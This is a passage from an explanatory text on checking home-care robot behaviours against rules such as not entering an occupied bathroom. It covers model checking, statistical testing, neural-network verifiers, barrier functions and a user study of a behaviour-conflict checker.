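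Gainer's undergraduate dissertation, *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, describes CRutoN, a program that turns the Care-O-bot's rules into input for NuSMV. It converts the text of the rules into an intermediate form that lists the facts, the behaviours and their priorities, then generates the model from that form. The rules in the database had no fixed grammar, so CRutoN lets a user describe each new form of rule once and recognises it afterwards. It needed help only once while translating the original rules, with a behaviour that had no condition. Gainer also managed to describe every new form of rule in a second set from Hertfordshire. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later presented the program in *CRutoN* (2017), a paper at a formal methods conference.

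Model checking produced the same seven verdicts for the generated model as for the hand-built one. This is encouraging, but both models rest on the same understanding of how the robot works, and the seven properties test only part of it.

With its default settings, CRutoN ignored conditions such as "has been open for more than 30 seconds" and produced a model about one-eighth the size of the handmade one. With those conditions included, the generated model was about twice the size of the handmade one. These figures count all possible combinations of values. The handmade model had fewer reachable states than either generated version because its designers had taken shortcuts. For example, when the user chose an option on the screen, the handmade model changed all the robot's internal flags in one step, whereas the generated model changed them one at a time.

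Automatic translation can introduce mistakes. CRutoN assumes that the behaviours a user triggers from the screen have no conditions. This was true of both sets of rules that Gainer examined, but if it were false for another robot, the model of that robot would be inaccurate. The program also corrects small inconsistencies in names automatically. This is convenient when someone has misspelt "fridge", but if a similar program merged two sensors called "bathroom 1" and "bathroom 2", the resulting proof would apply to a model that did not match the house.

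### Why the search grows

Each Boolean fact that an engineer adds to a model can double the number of states. Ten facts allow 1,024 combinations, 20 allow about a million and 30 allow about a billion. Computer scientists call this the state explosion problem, and it is the main reason a check that takes seconds for one robot may never finish for another.

How fast a model grows depends on what the engineer adds. The Care-O-bot runs one behaviour at a time, so a single variable with one value per behaviour can record which one is running. If all 31 could run at once, the model would need 31 separate facts, with more than two billion combinations. Tracking time can also add many states. In the bathroom model, one fact records whether the tap has run for ten minutes. Replacing it with a counter from 0 to 600 seconds would mean 601 values instead of two, and would raise the number of possible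 states from 12 to 3,606.

Some ways of shrinking the problem do not change the result of the check. NuSMV can represent large sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state. It can also leave out variables that have no influence on the property being checked, an option that Dixon and colleagues used. For example, if nothing the robot does near the bathroom depends on the television, NuSMV can ignore the television when checking the bathroom rule.

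### What abstraction removes

Other simplifications do lose information. Dixon and colleagues left out delays and time limits of 60 seconds or less, and they measured the hour without television in steps of 15 minutes. This made little difference to their seven properties, which concern the order of events. But a model like this could not check a rule that the robot must leave an occupied bathroom within ten seconds, because it leaves out times that short. Dixon said in 2020 that a different model checker would handle timing and uncertainty better.

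They also left out the robot's movements, so in their model the robot is in one place and then in another. They recommend using model checking for a robot's high-level decisions and other methods for its low-level movement. In a house where the bathroom has two doors and the shortest way from the bedroom to the kitchen goes through it, the robot could break the bathroom rule on its way to fetch a drink. A model with only "bedroom" and "kitchen" as places would not include the trip through the bathroom, and the checker would approve the behaviour.

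Abstraction can also add runs that the robot could never perform, as when the robot and a person entered the bathroom in the same step. The checker then reports a spurious violation. *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The checker starts with a coarse model that allows everything the detailed model allows, and possibly more, so if the coarse model never breaks a prohibition, the detailed model doesn't either. If the checker finds a violation, it tests whether the same thing can happen in the detailed model. If it can't happen there, the checker adds detail to the coarse model and searches again.

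For a regulatory rule, it is better to start from a model that allows too many runs than from one that omits some, because a missing run can lead to the approval of a harmful behaviour. The extra runs can produce spurious violations, but these only waste time and may lead to the refusal of a harmless behaviour.

### Learned policies that can be repaired

So far, the robot has responded to each situation by following a rule that somebody wrote. *Learn-verify-repair* checks policies that a robot has learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) describes three steps: the robot learns a policy, a probabilistic model checker tests it against the safety requirements, and a repair program makes local changes until the policy meets them.

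A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the robot is to reach a forbidden state, using a model in which each transition has a probability. Suppose a learned policy is a table with one action for each situation, and the action for a closed bathroom door with the tap running is "enter". If somebody is inside on 70 per cent of these occasions, the probability of a violation is 70 per cent. A repair could change the action to "knock, and enter if nobody answers". If one occupant in ten fails to answer, the probability falls to 7 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, a second repair could add another knock, which lowers the probability to 0.7 per cent.

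The last figure assumes that missing the first knock does not make someone more likely to miss the second. Someone wearing headphones or who has fainted will miss both, so the true figure could be close to 7 per cent. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Someone also has to decide what probability is acceptable.

The program repairs the policy greedily, making the most useful change available at each point rather than searching for the best policy overall. It can therefore stop at a policy that is safe but does its job badly. In the example, it could reach zero violations at once by changing the action to "do nothing", but the bath would overflow.

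The 2015 work reports that the method had been effective in earlier test cases, which it describes as relatively simple and confined. It then tests a more realistic case, in which a robot leaves the factory with one policy, which its user tunes at home. The test was meant to show whether the probability of a collision with a person was negligible, and whether the method could repair strategies that became unsafe after tuning. But the method depends on a model small enough to search. A neural network that chooses actions from camera images can receive too many different inputs for a table like the one above, so checking it requires other methods.

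### From the model to the real robot

The Care-O-bot studies support the objection that a proof holds only for the model, since the requirement that the robot reach the kitchen was true in one model of the robot and false in another. Webster, Western and colleagues accept this objection, so they check the same requirement by model checking, simulation and experiments with a real robot. Simulation is a form of testing, but it can include the robot's actual control code and much more physical detail than a formal model. Experiments are the most realistic and the most expensive.

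They tried this on BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that hands a person an object as part of a joint assembly job. Dixon's talk describes the task with a table leg as the object. The robot picks up the leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The person says they are ready too, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then has a limited time to determine whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. It should let go only if all three are true. Its sensors are sometimes wrong, so it may drop the leg when nobody is holding it, or hold on when it should let go.

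For the model checking, the team hand-built a model that included both clocks and probabilities. For the simulation, they ran the robot's code with a simulated person and added small programs that reported whether each requirement was met. Random behaviour by the simulated person would seldom have produced a complete handover, so they also used a formal model to find sequences of actions that would. The experiments took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where a motion-tracking system followed the person's head and hand.

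The three methods disagreed at first. Such a disagreement can come from a mistake in a model, in how a requirement was written, or in the software tools. The team looked for the causes, corrected the models and requirements, and repeated the checks until the results matched.

The disagreements are the strongest argument for the approach, because each one pointed to a problem that a single method might have hidden. The final agreement is weaker evidence, because people decide which model to correct and could keep adjusting until the answers match. If everyone misreads the original requirement in the same way, all three methods will confirm the mistake. Webster and colleagues warn against using one formal model for both proof and testing, since any errors in it would affect both. They built their simulator separately, although some of its tests came from a formal model.

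For the tap behaviour, model checking could find the case where a person walks in while the robot is on its way. A simulation with the real code might show that the robot reads the bathroom sensor only once a minute, and an experiment might show that its camera misses someone behind a shower curtain. Only the experiment needs the robot or another like it. A manufacturer could do this for behaviours that it sells to thousands of homes, but hardly for every rule that an owner creates.

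The manufacturer also cannot count on owners to notice and overrule a bad behaviour. Dixon reports an experiment in the Robot House in which 40 people carried out tasks with a robot that either worked properly or seemed faulty. The faults appeared to lower people's opinion of the robot's reliability, but not their willingness to follow its instructions. Their willingness seemed to depend more on the task, especially on whether its effects were irreversible.

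## Offline checking of neural-network policies by testing and proof

A model checker can search the tap behaviour because an engineer can read its condition and its action, but a trained policy contains neither. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks trained to steer a Turtlebot, a wheeled research robot, to a target without a map. Each network took in seven distances from a laser scanner and two numbers giving the target's position. Two layers of 32 artificial neurons each turned these into scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The most common kind of neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A network of this size has about 1,500 weights and constants, and none of them corresponds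 to a rule such as "go straight on if the way to the target is clear".

The researchers observed the trained robots and found that policies that reached the target in about 95 per cent of attempts still behaved in unwanted ways. Some turned back and forth on the spot. Others made a long series of right turns where a few left turns would have done, or failed to move towards a target straight ahead although the path was clear.

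An offline checker can test the policy by running it many times and judging the recordings, or try to prove that it complies by calculating what the network can output over a range of inputs at once. Listing the network's response to every input would take too long. If each of the nine inputs had only 100 possible values, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

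### Judging recorded runs

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing method for regulators who cannot inspect a policy's internals. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic and collects recordings of the robot at work. A program then calculates each recording's robustness under each rule, meaning the margin by which the robot kept or broke that rule. The regulator sends the results and a recommendation to the designers, who can retrain the policy. Because the method uses only recordings, it works the same way for a network of any size.

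One of the two experiments used a racing game. In the other, a simulated Turtlebot had to reach random targets in an arena five metres square while avoiding obstacles, under three rules:

- No sharp turns: if the robot turns faster than a set rate, it must return to a gentle rate within 50 time steps and stay there for at least five. This reduces wear on the wheels.
- Timed completion: the robot must reach the target within 800 steps.
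- No lingering: if the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must move away within 50 steps.

The team recorded 100 runs of the original policy and 100 of the retrained one:

| Rule | Runs that complied before | Runs that complied after | Change in percentage points | Worst margin before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharp turns | 9% | 36% | 27 | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Timed completion | 18% | 54% | 36 | −1.65, −0.88 |
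| No lingering | 45% | 67% | 22 | −0.23, −0.23 |

Expressed as relative increases, these gains are 300, 200 and 49 per cent, which sound more impressive because the original policy was so poor. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. A caption in the revised version gives the gain for sharp turns as 53 per cent, which matches neither the 27 points nor the 300 per cent. The headline average gain of 43.8 per cent over six rules seems to depend on that figure. The abstract also reports a 27 per cent improvement on a real robot, but 27 points is the gain in simulation, and the description of the real-world test gives no compliance rates.

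ROVER summarises the margins for each rule in three ways: their total over all runs, the worst single margin, and the average margin among the runs that broke the rule. The total can hide violations, because wide margins in some runs can outweigh them. Before retraining, the total for the lingering rule was positive, at 2.05, although 55 of the 100 runs broke that rule. The retrained policy broke two of the three rules less often, but its worst violation of each was as large as before.

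If violations are frequent and severe, the regulator recommends improving the policy. If the worst violation is far more severe than the average one, it recommends studying the rare failures. Experts can give each rule a weight and combine the results into one safety score. This suits design goals better than legal requirements, because a robot should not be able to make up for entering an occupied bathroom by turning smoothly.

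In response to the results, the designers of the Turtlebot policy added a small penalty for abrupt changes in turning, increased the penalty for being close to obstacles, and trained the policy for a few hundred episodes beyond the original 500. Statistical tests suggest that the improvement was not due to chance. But the original policy was badly trained, and the researchers did not compare the retrained policy with one given the same extra training under the old penalties, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback. The retrained policy still broke each rule in at least a third of its runs, and a regulator would presumably have sent it back. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that each round of testing and retraining takes considerable time and that the number of rounds is hard to predict.

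### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that a later version of the policy completes every run without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If the policy breaks a rule in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

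(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20.

After a hundred clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is therefore still about 3 per cent. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, which take 25 hours on one robot at 30 seconds a run, or just over three hours on eight robots. A single violation among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the tester would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second violation, to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. Even that rate may be too high, because 10,000 home robots that each encounter an occupied bathroom once a day would make ten intrusions a day between them.

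The calculation also depends on which runs the tester counts. Three thousand runs in an empty house do not test how the robot treats people. Sakano and colleagues accept that their method may not suit rules about situations that rarely or never occur in the recordings. A tester can put someone in the bathroom for every run, but if it is always the same standing adult, the bound may not hold for a child or for someone lying in the bath.

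The count of test runs starts again from zero after retraining, because the earlier runs were of a different policy. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 versions of a policy, each with a true violation rate of 1 in 1,000, and gives each version 3,000 runs. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will show none is about 64 per cent. A regulator who sees only the successful test would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

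### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation makes testing much faster. If a simulator runs ten times faster than real time and a manufacturer runs 100 copies of it, 3,000 half-minute runs take 90 seconds. The resulting bound on the violation rate applies only to the simulated robot, and extra runs do not correct errors in the simulator. A million runs without a violation would show that the rate in simulation is probably below 3 in a million, but if the simulated bathroom has no shower curtain, the rate in a real one could be far higher.

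The Turtlebot experiments give mixed evidence on how well simulated results transfer. Corsi and colleagues found that their physical robot behaved much as it had in simulation. In the ROVER study, the retrained policy reached its target in a real arena, where the original had often failed. But the robot turned more often than it had in simulation, which matters for a policy with a rule about turning. The real arena was only a quarter of the area of the simulated one, and the team had halved the robot's speed. Both studies used laser distances and had no people in the scene. A simulator for the bathroom rule would also have to reproduce steam, mirrors and how people come and go.

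A manufacturer can use simulation to find failures as well as count them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), calls this falsification. A search program picks a starting situation, runs the policy and measures the margin. It then changes the situation slightly, keeps the change if it reduces the margin, and repeats this until the margin becomes negative or time runs out. In the bathroom example, it might move the simulated person further behind the door each time, until the robot no longer detects them.

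Falsification needs few assumptions about the network and can find a rare failure much sooner than random runs would. But if it finds none, the 3/n calculation doesn't apply, because the program chose its runs deliberately. It makes sense to search for failures and correct them first, then start the random runs that produce a bound. Some of these runs should be on a real robot. Three hundred would take two and a half hours and, if none broke a rule, would bound the real violation rate at 1 per cent.

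Testers can sometimes extend their results to starting positions they haven't tried. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples many starting states and estimates how quickly the margin of compliance can change between them. Suppose that in a run from one starting point, the robot stays 30 centimetres farther from a person than the rule requires, and that moving the starting point by one centimetre changes this margin by at most two centimetres. Every start within 15 centimetres of the tested point then also complies. With enough tested points, these circles overlap and cover the whole room. The method's main weakness is that the estimated rate of change can be too low, because a network can react abruptly to a small difference that no sample included.

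### Calculating what a network can do

A network verifier checks a whole range of inputs without sampling them. An engineer gives it the network, the permitted range of each input, and a description of the forbidden output. The verifier searches the range for an input that produces such an output. As in model checking, it returns a counterexample or a proof that none exists. It may also run out of time or memory and give no answer.

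A toy network sets a robot's speed from two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons output a − b and b − a, with any negative value replaced by zero. The speed is the sum of the two outputs and must stay below 1.5.

The verifier first bounds the output of each neuron. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Their sum, the speed, therefore lies between 0 and 2, which does not rule out a forbidden speed such as 1.8. This bound is too loose because the two neurons can never both be above zero, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second neuron outputs zero and the speed is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and the speed is b − a, which is also at most 1. The speed therefore stays below 1.5 for every possible pair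 of readings, which no number of test runs could have established.

The same method, called branch and bound, works on larger networks, but the number of cases can double with each neuron. The 64 neurons in the Turtlebot network have about 18 billion billion possible combinations of "zero" and "above zero". Verifiers avoid most of these because many neurons stay in one state within a small enough range of inputs. They also use tighter bounds than the simple ranges above. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, encloses each neuron's output between sloping lines that depend on the inputs. This keeps some of the information about how neurons vary together, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

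### Proofs for the Turtlebot

Corsi and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to check whether their robots still had the three bad habits. They had trained some policies in the usual way and others with a penalty for breaking rules against those habits. They selected 60 policies of each kind, all with success rates above 85 per cent, and allowed up to 36 hours for each check:

| Rule | Usual training: violated, proved, no answer | Training with rules: violated, proved, no answer |
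|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60, 0, 0 | 22, 38, 0 |
| No turns of more than 180 degrees | 51, 0, 9 | 0, 41, 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60, 0, 0 | 9, 34, 17 |

The verification tool Marabou proved compliance in 113 of the 180 checks on policies trained with the rules and in none of the checks on those trained without them. Robots trained with the rules also had a higher success rate at their task, about 95 per cent compared with 87 per cent for usual training.

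A proof attempt can find faults that rarely appear in testing, such as turning back and forth. In simulation, robots trained the usual way did this about 13 times per episode, while those trained with the rules almost never did. Marabou still found inputs that triggered it in 22 of the 60 policies. Some of these inputs may never occur in practice, because seven arbitrary distances may not match any possible room. An engineer can narrow the permitted range to exclude impossible readings, but too narrow a range may also exclude real ones from the proof.

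Thirty-six of the checks on policies trained with the rules produced no answer. At 36 hours each, they would have taken 54 days of computing, even though the networks were tiny by current standards. An owner seeking approval for a new behaviour could wait a day and a half for each rule and still not know whether the robot complied.

The study's three rules concern wasted time and energy, and none of them forbids a collision. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they claim in the introduction that the method produces agents that are safe to deploy in any environment. They acknowledge later in the paper that it does not completely guarantee safety.

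### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers can now work on much larger networks, at least for some questions. An annual competition compares them on standard problems and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Time limits in that track ranged from 20 seconds a problem to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

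That network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants). The 18 problems set for it are to determine whether changes to an image, from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, can alter the classification. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary. Some image-generating networks in the competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

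Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent robot policies, are harder to verify. For one set of problems, the benchmark's organisers cut image transformers down to two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. These networks classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. No benchmark in the 2026 competition includes a vision-language-action model, a network, usually with billions of parameters, that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Manganaris and colleagues report that current tools often cannot analyse transformers or diffusion models (networks that build up an action from random noise), although researchers have begun to extend the tools to them.

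The questions in the competition are also much narrower than a regulatory rule. Many are about whether a small change to one image can change the network's answer. One set uses indoor scenes and moves a robot's camera by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for this set could show that a person detector still finds the man in the bath after the camera shifts by that amount, but not that it finds him from the doorway or finds anybody else.

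Stating the rule is difficult, as is computing the answer. An engineer can specify "any distance between 0.2 and 3 metres" as a range of inputs, but nobody can write limits on pixel values that include every image of an occupied bathroom and exclude every image of an empty one. One solution, used in a benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, is to join the policy to a second network that generates camera images. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so a proof can cover a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. The result depends on whether the generated images resemble what the real camera records.

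Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce accuracy. One image classifier in the competition report was right about 84 per cent of the time. For 66 per cent of images, a verifier could prove that the classifier's answer was right and would stay the same under tiny changes to the pixels. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

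Verifiers themselves contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, but 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and 955 for an early version of Agate. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's processor rounds its results, so the verdict can change if an input is extremely close to the limit.

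### From one decision to a whole run

A proof about a neural network usually covers one decision, but a robot makes many in a row, and each changes what its sensors measure next. To check a whole run, the verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates every action the policy might choose there, and works out every state the robot could be in one step later. It repeats this for each step. If none of the resulting sets includes a forbidden state, then in the model, no run of that length from those starting states breaks the rule.

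Each set is slightly too large because the program has to enclose an irregular region in a simpler shape, and the excess accumulates. Suppose the robot's position is uncertain by 10 centimetres and the uncertainty grows by 10 per cent at each step. If the robot receives 30 commands a second, the uncertainty reaches about 1.7 metres after 30 steps, or one second. The calculation then cannot show that the robot stays out of the bathroom, even if it always would. More precise shapes slow this growth but take longer to compute. According to Manganaris and colleagues, these methods also need a highly accurate model without randomness, and most of the successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

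A verifier can use a barrier function to prove that a policy is safe without following the robot step by step. The function assigns a number to every state, negative for safe states and positive for forbidden ones. If the robot starts with a negative number and the policy never lets the number rise above zero, the robot never reaches a forbidden state, however long it runs. For a robot approaching an occupied bathroom, the number could be its stopping distance minus its distance from the threshold. The verifier then only has to prove that the policy brakes whenever this number gets close to zero.

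For more complicated robots, engineers often train a second network to act as the barrier function. Since training uses a limited number of runs, this network may be wrong in states that training did not cover, so a verifier has to check it as well. The 2026 competition includes nine control tasks of this kind, in which the proof must hold for every state within set limits. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state. Those numbers might be enough for a wheeled robot's position, direction and speed, but not for a camera image.

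Barrier functions also suit only certain requirements, mainly that the robot stays within a safe set of states. They cannot directly show that the robot raises the alarm within a minute of a fall. Testing can easily check that rule, since a program only has to search the recording for the alarm, but the tests cover only staged falls.

Given these limits, a home robot would be easier to check if its designers separated the network that detects people from the part that decides where to go. Manganaris and colleagues describe a similar division in self-driving cars, using a search program to look for failures in the control software and for errors in the vision network that could cause them. For the home robot, a verifier could prove that the deciding part never sends the robot through the bathroom door while the detector reports a person. Testers could then use photographs and visits to real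 bathrooms to measure how often the detector misses someone, without running the whole robot each time. If 3,000 independent trials with different people produced no misses, the miss rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, and the proof would rule out intrusions from any other cause that the model includes.

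## Checking a behaviour at the moment a user teaches it

A manufacturer can spend days testing a policy before installing it in thousands of homes, but an owner who has just taught a robot to respond to a running tap wants the result before leaving the screen. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) describe a check they built for this situation and tried on the Care-O-bot in the Robot House. The robot stays in service during the check, and the owner sees any warning before the new behaviour takes effect.

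In the teaching system TeachMe, the owner first specifies what the robot should do and then when it should do it. To have the robot say that the kettle is on, the owner sends it to the kitchen entrance, presses "learn it", types the sentence it should speak and presses the button again. The owner then picks the kettle from a list of events in the kitchen. The house has more than 60 sensors covering doors, furniture, electrical appliances and water flow, so a running tap can also serve as an event. A condition can also include recent events, such as the doorbell ringing in the last ten seconds.

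TeachMe stores each behaviour in a database as a set of preconditions, a list of actions and a priority. A behaviour is due when all its preconditions are true, and if several are due, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. Technicians can set priorities, but the simple interface for owners gives every new behaviour the same priority. If several due behaviours have equal priority, the robot runs the first one returned by the database, which can return them in any order. An owner could therefore teach the robot two sensible behaviours and find that one of them never runs.

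### When one behaviour blocks another

Koay and colleagues use the term "behaviour interference" for this kind of clash, in which one behaviour prevents, or may prevent, another from running. Their program, the Behaviour Checker, uses a form of static analysis to compare the new behaviour with each existing one. It checks whether one set of preconditions contains the other and which behaviour has the higher priority.

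In their example, the robot already has behaviour A, "if the fridge door is open, go to the kitchen". The owner adds behaviour B, which has two preconditions, an open fridge door and a person on the sofa, and sends the robot over to tell that person about the fridge. B's preconditions include A's only precondition, so A is due whenever B is. What happens then depends on the priorities:

| Priorities | Relation | Effect |
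|---|---|---|
| A 30, B 10 | A overrides B | B never runs |
| A 10, B 10 | A interferes with B, and B potentially interferes with A | With someone on the sofa, the robot may run either |
| A 10, B 30 | B potentially overrides A | With someone on the sofa, the robot runs B instead of A |

The general definitions use P(x) for the set of preconditions of behaviour x, and ⊆ for "is contained in":

- x overrides y if P(x) ⊆ P(y) and x has the higher priority.
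- x interferes with y if P(x) ⊆ P(y) and the priorities are equal.
- x potentially overrides y if P(y) ⊆ P(x) and x has the higher priority.
- x potentially interferes with y if P(y) ⊆ P(x) and the priorities are equal.

The word "potentially" covers cases in which x has extra preconditions that may never come true. For example, if nobody ever sits on the sofa, B never interferes with A.

The program can check the robot's whole database in less than a second because comparing sets is simple. If several definitions apply, it reports only the most severe. From most to least severe, they are overriding, interference, potential overriding and potential interference. The program shows one existing behaviour at a time so that a long list doesn't overwhelm the owner.

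The program compares preconditions as items on a list, so it cannot detect that "between 10 and 11 o'clock" falls within "morning". Koay and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their check only handles preconditions joined by "and". The program also reports nothing when neither set of preconditions contains the other. "If the doorbell rings, go to the front door" and "if the fridge door is open, go to the kitchen" share no precondition, but both can be triggered at once and the robot can only be in one place. This omission is partly sensible, because almost any two events in a house can coincide, and an owner warned about every such pair would soon stop reading the warnings.

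Comparing behaviours in pairs can also miss problems that arise only when three interact. *SHACR* (2026), a framework for resolving conflicts in smart-home automation, describes three rules at the entrance to a flat. One starts the robot vacuum regularly, and another unlocks the front door when the system registers that someone is present. Because the rules share a sensor, they can together leave the flat unlocked, although none is wrong by itself.

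The Behaviour Checker finds conflicts between behaviours but does not detect breaches of regulation. If the robot has no other behaviour for a running tap, the tap behaviour passes without a warning, even though it will send the robot into the bathroom while people are bathing. The check is of some indirect use for rules that require the robot to act. For example, if one behaviour is meant to raise the alarm after a fall, a regulator would want to know that no other behaviour overrides it.

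### The user study

Twenty people aged 26 to 69 tried the system. Eight had programmed robots before. Each played a newly hired technician who had to set up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. The assignment included two deliberate conflicts between instructions. In the first, the robot had to go to the kitchen entrance and raise its tray when the kettle was on, but a later instruction required it to ask about tea and go to the sofa under the same condition. In the second, the robot had to both go to the kitchen and make an announcement when the fridge door was open.

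Everyone did one part of the assignment with the checker on and the other with it off, and half had it on first. They tested what they had taught on the real robot in both parts, and then filled in a questionnaire:

| Average rating | Checker on | Checker off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 80.12 | 78.38 | Not significant |
| "Helped me resolve inconsistencies", from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | p < 0.01, r = 0.60 |
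| "Helped me understand how behaviours can interfere", from 1 to 5 | 4.45 | 3.8 | p < 0.05, r = 0.57 |

The p values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two answers. The r values measure effect size, and Koay and colleagues describe both as moderate. With the checker on, 15 of the 20 said the system had probably or definitely helped them resolve inconsistencies, compared with nine when it was off. Both usability scores are well above 68, the usual average for this questionnaire, so the warnings do not seem to have made the system harder to use.

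These ratings show how helpful people found the system. The study did not measure how many of them removed the clash, which matters more for safety. People also learned something without the checker. Those who began with it switched off gave an average of 4.0 for understanding interference before seeing any warning, probably because they had watched the robot fail to do what they had taught it. This is a harmless way to learn about a clash over the kettle, but nobody should have to discover a breach of the bathroom rule by watching the robot enter while someone is inside.

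Koay and colleagues found no significant effect of programming experience, and they suggest that people without technical training can understand interference if the system reports it well. But the study had only eight people in one group and 12 in the other, so it could easily have missed a real difference. They list the small sample as a major limitation, along with its uneven mix of gender and experience. Each person attended only one session, there were no video recordings, and the study compared only having the checker with not having it, rather than different designs. They recommend larger studies with older adults and people with dementia, ideally in their own homes.

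### Testing a behaviour against a rule

A similar comparison could test a behaviour against a regulatory rule. An engineer would first list the conditions under which a rule forbids each action. For "go to the bathroom", the condition would be "the bathroom is occupied". When an owner teaches a behaviour that includes this action, a program would check whether the behaviour's preconditions and that condition can all be true at the same time.

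For the original tap behaviour, the program checks whether "the tap has run for ten minutes" and "the bathroom is occupied" can both be true. They can, so it warns the owner and can give the example of the tap running while somebody is in the bathroom. If the owner adds the precondition "the bathroom is empty", the behaviour passes because the three statements cannot all be true together.

The Behaviour Checker's comparison would have missed the conflict, because neither "the tap has run for ten minutes" nor "the bathroom is occupied" contains the other. Answering the new question requires a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make a set of statements true. Koay and colleagues suggest using such a solver to extend their check to preconditions with "or" and "not". With only a handful of facts, the solver should still return an answer almost immediately.

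Missing information causes different errors in the two checks. The Behaviour Checker misses an overlap if nobody has recorded that ten o'clock is in the morning. If nobody has recorded that "empty" and "occupied" are opposites, the rule check treats them as compatible and raises a false alarm, which is better than missing a violation of a regulatory rule.

The list of actions is a weaker point. Suppose the owner teaches the robot, "At eight in the evening, come to me and remind me to take my tablets". The action names a person instead of a room, and the owner may be in the bath at eight. To catch this, the engineer has to mark "come to me" as an action that can lead to any room. The owner would then get a warning about a useful behaviour, and could add "unless I am in the bathroom" or have the robot call from the hall.

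The reworded tap behaviour is still only partly safe, because its preconditions apply when the robot sets off. The rule check covers only that moment, so it misses the counterexample that a model checker finds, in which somebody walks in while the robot is on its way. Even if the robot checks again at the door, somebody may walk in once it is inside. The robot then needs another behaviour, "if I am in the bathroom and it is occupied, leave", which must be able to interrupt whatever the robot is doing. The Behaviour Checker would be useful again here to confirm that nothing overrides this behaviour.

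### Why not use a model checker?

Koay and colleagues considered adding each new behaviour to a model of the robot and checking the whole model. They chose the simpler comparison partly because it was fast, but mainly because they did not know how to explain a model checker's output to an owner. A counterexample is written in the model's variables, and the owner would have to work out which instruction caused the problem. An owner can much more easily act on a message such as "These two behaviours both start when the kettle is on".

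Model checking could be fast enough for a robot this simple. The earlier study of the Care-O-bot checked seven properties in 65 seconds, and CRutoN could generate the model automatically. An owner might accept a minute's wait for a behaviour that will run for years. Koay and colleagues say their comparison does not give the same level of verification as a full search, and propose combining it with model checkers once there is a way to translate the results.

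Later systems have made some progress on translating rules into temporal logic. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) adds a model checker to a planning assistant for people without technical training. In one scenario, a counsellor must escort family members to a room one at a time without leaving certain relatives alone together. A language model proposes a plan, and a rule translator turns the counsellor's requirements into temporal logic and then back into ordinary language so that the counsellor can correct them. The model checker tests the plan and reports any violations to both the counsellor and the language model. In a study with 12 people, this process improved participants' ratings of plan quality and of their own satisfaction.

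*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar confirmation step for robot tasks. A language model translates an instruction, such as bringing a toy to a whiteboard, into a logical formula, and a simple program replaces each symbol with a fixed English phrase. The user confirms the result or says what is wrong, and the correction goes back to the language model. Fixed phrases are a good choice because a second language model might produce a fluent sentence that hides an error in the formula.

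Both systems make it easier to confirm what a formula requires, but a readable rule does not by itself explain a ten-step counterexample. Most of the bathroom counterexample fits into one sentence, "somebody could walk in while the robot is on its way". A program could fill in a template for such sentences from the states in which the relevant facts change.

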